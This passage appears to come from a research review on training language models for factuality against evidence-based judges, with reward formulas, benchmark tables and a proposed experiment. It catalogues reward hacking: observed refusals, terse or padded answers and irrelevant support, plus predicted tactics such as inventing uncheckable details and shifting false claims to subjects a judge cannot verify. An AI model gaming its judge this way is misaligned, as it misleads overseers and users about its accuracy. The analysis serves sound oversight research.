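| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| No contradiction | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The gains from evidence are large, and they probably don't come only from exploiting the training judge, because a different model measured the false claims. In biographies, the model mostly stopped making claims it would have gotten wrong. The number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

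This experiment comes closest to testing training with and without retrieval, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The judge without evidence rated general quality, so the two judges differed in their instructions as well as their access to evidence. The judge was also four times the size of the larger trained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether evidence can make up for a weaker judge.

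Other attempts look much less successful. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be factual, not including Chen and colleagues' method. None reproduced in full, and when they applied each of them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, none gave a substantial improvement. FactAlign's released model did improve on its starting point, but a version retrained on less varied data got worse.

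One of the five came from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which argues that a judge without evidence is inadequate because even the best models can't reliably assess long answers from memory. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, the main part of its reward is

*S* / (1 + *T*)

with further terms for detail and relevance. An answer with one supported claim out of two gets 0.33, while one with ten out of twenty gets 0.48. Both are half right, but the longer one earns more. In the reproduction, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%.

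This doesn't refute the original result, because Amatya and colleagues ran about a tenth of the original training and updated only a small part of the model. Chen and colleagues trained with a similar reward and saw a large drop in false claims, so the amount of training could explain much of the difference.

The reproduction's results also depended heavily on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. A developer could therefore change a model's apparent accuracy more by switching sources than by switching training methods.

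Live search also slows training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 1,056 seconds per training step for a reward based on the FActScore checker, compared with 127 for one that uses checklists prepared in advance. Saving pages beforehand, as Chen and colleagues did, is faster and stops the model from influencing which pages are saved. But those pages may not cover claims the model later learns to make.

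### Rewarding citations

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward search agents for citing evidence as well as for finding the correct answer. Suppose the question asks which operating-systems researcher teaches in a certain port city and studied under the winner of a certain prize, and the answer is Ilse Marwick. Before training, a language model splits the question into statements for the agent to establish:

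1. The researcher works on operating systems.
2. The researcher teaches at a particular university.
3. That university is in the port city.
4. A particular adviser supervised the researcher.
5. That adviser won the prize.

The judge first checks whether the agent's final response names the researcher, the university and the adviser. It then reads what the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, up to 20 pages, and decides which statements they support. Finally, a program checks which supported statements connect to the answer. If the agent names a famous prizewinner who never supervised Marwick, statement 5 is true but statement 4 has no support, so nothing links the prize to her. The agent gets credit for three of the five statements, a score of 0.6.

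The total reward is

reward = *R*ₒ × (0.7 + 0.3 × *C* / *C*_max)

where *R*ₒ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, *C* is the citation score and *C*_max is the best citation score in the group. If another response scored 0.8, this one earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations.

The table shows the percentage of questions that a 4-billion-parameter agent answered correctly on four search benchmarks after different kinds of training.

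| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Correct answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Correct answer and citations | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Same, without the connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Citations rewarded for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

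Rewarding citations clearly helped. Agents rewarded only for correct answers learned shortcuts, such as settling on an answer that fit the last few clues without checking the others. With the citation reward, they searched more and cited more pages.

The last row is the most worrying for oversight. A wrong answer could earn at most 0.3, yet the agent ended up worse on every benchmark than before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lv and colleagues explain that when a group contains few correct answers, a wrong answer with good citations can score above the group's average, so training makes such answers more likely. This is the base-rate problem again. The researchers could avoid it because they knew the correct answers, but an overseer usually doesn't.

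The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, was also much larger than the agents. People agreed with it on 95% of 164 decisions about whether citations supported a statement. But those decisions came from ten responses that an agent wrote before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how accurate the judge was once the agents had learned what it rewards.

### What a model can learn instead of accuracy

Researchers have already seen several ways in which models raise evidence-based rewards without becoming more useful. Others are only predictions.

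| Behavior | Status |
|---|---|
| Giving very short answers | Observed by Chen and colleagues, and by Amatya and colleagues |
| Refusing to answer | Observed in some of Amatya and colleagues' runs |
| Making vague or trivially true statements | Observed by Chen and colleagues |
| Adding true but irrelevant claims | Observed by Chen and colleagues |
| Supporting side facts that have no link to the answer | Observed by Zhang, Lv and colleagues |
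| Citing huge numbers of pages | Predicted, and the limit of 20 pages is meant to prevent it |
| Citing pages that only look supportive | Predicted |
| Preferring answers that are easy to confirm | Predicted |
| Inventing details that no page contradicts | Predicted |

Some of the observed behaviors follow from the reward values. KnowRL, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when 2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* must exceed two-thirds. On hard questions, a model can therefore maximize its expected reward by refusing nearly everything, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

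Chen and colleagues' reward favors caution even more, since "I don't know" always earns 1. A separate penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior keeps the model answering. When they set this penalty too low, the model gave short, uninformative answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) notes that designers add detail and relevance to VeriScore-based rewards to prevent overly short responses, but rewarding detail can encourage padding.

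Amatya and colleagues found that the *S* / (1 + *T*) reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which they call reward hacking. But 36% of the biographies from the model trained on that reward contained such claims, at the bottom of the 36–46% range for the models that wrote long answers. The reward creates an incentive to pad answers, but the model doesn't seem to have learned to pad more than the others in that short training run.

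The predicted behaviors would be harder to notice. Under a rule that punishes only contradictions, a model could invent a workshop paper for Marwick and earn the full reward because no page contradicts it. A rule that requires support would instead encourage silence about obscure people, as FactAlign's two labels might. Chen and colleagues counted unsupported claims as false in their tests, and the model still improved, so it can't have relied mainly on invention for those subjects. But they excluded prompts with very few pages from training, and the problem should be worst on those prompts.

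### Training the judge as well

A developer can also train the judge. AgentV-RL does this with a 4-billion-parameter model that plans a series of checks, carries them out with a tool and gives a verdict. The model receives a reward of +1 if its verdict is correct and −1 otherwise, so the developer needs training questions with known answers.

The judge trained on mathematics, using a tool that ran Python code. Zhang, Fu and colleagues then gave it web search and had it judge a larger, 8-billion-parameter model's answers to 150 HotpotQA questions. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 40% before this training and 63% for a 24-billion-parameter model without it. Its checking skill seems to have carried over from code to search, which is encouraging for small judges. However, Zhang, Fu and colleagues don't say whether the untrained models could also search, so the 26-point gain may reflect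 both training and retrieval.

The researchers used this judge to pick answers and suggest corrections. They didn't train another model against it, so we can't tell how long its advantage would last under such training. Retraining the judge on the candidate's newest outputs that mislead it would require new labels each time, as recalibration does.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of the same strong model against the same weak judge, with and without search. The questions would need known answers that the judge never sees. At least four rewards would be useful:

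- **Memory:** the judge uses only the question and the answer.
- **Empty search:** the judge gets the search prompt but no results, to separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the evidence.
- **Search:** the judge sees real results.
- **Known answers:** the reward is based on the correct answer, to show how much the model could have learned.

Repeating the first and third with a stronger judge would show whether search narrows the gap between the two judges. Throughout training, the researchers should measure the false acceptance rate on new answers, with separate figures for obscure subjects, and count the model's checkable claims. They should also compare searches based on the question with searches based on the candidate's wording.

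Whether the advantage survives training may depend on how freely the model can choose what to say. Suppose search exposes every false claim about 80% of subjects and none about the other 20%, and the judge accepts whatever it can't check. If false claims are spread evenly, the false acceptance rate is 20%. On short questions with one correct answer, the model can't change the subject, so training can't push the rate much higher unless the model also finds a way to make the judge misread its evidence. In a long biography, the model can move all of its false claims to the subjects that search can't check, and the false acceptance rate rises to 100% even though the search tool works as well as before.
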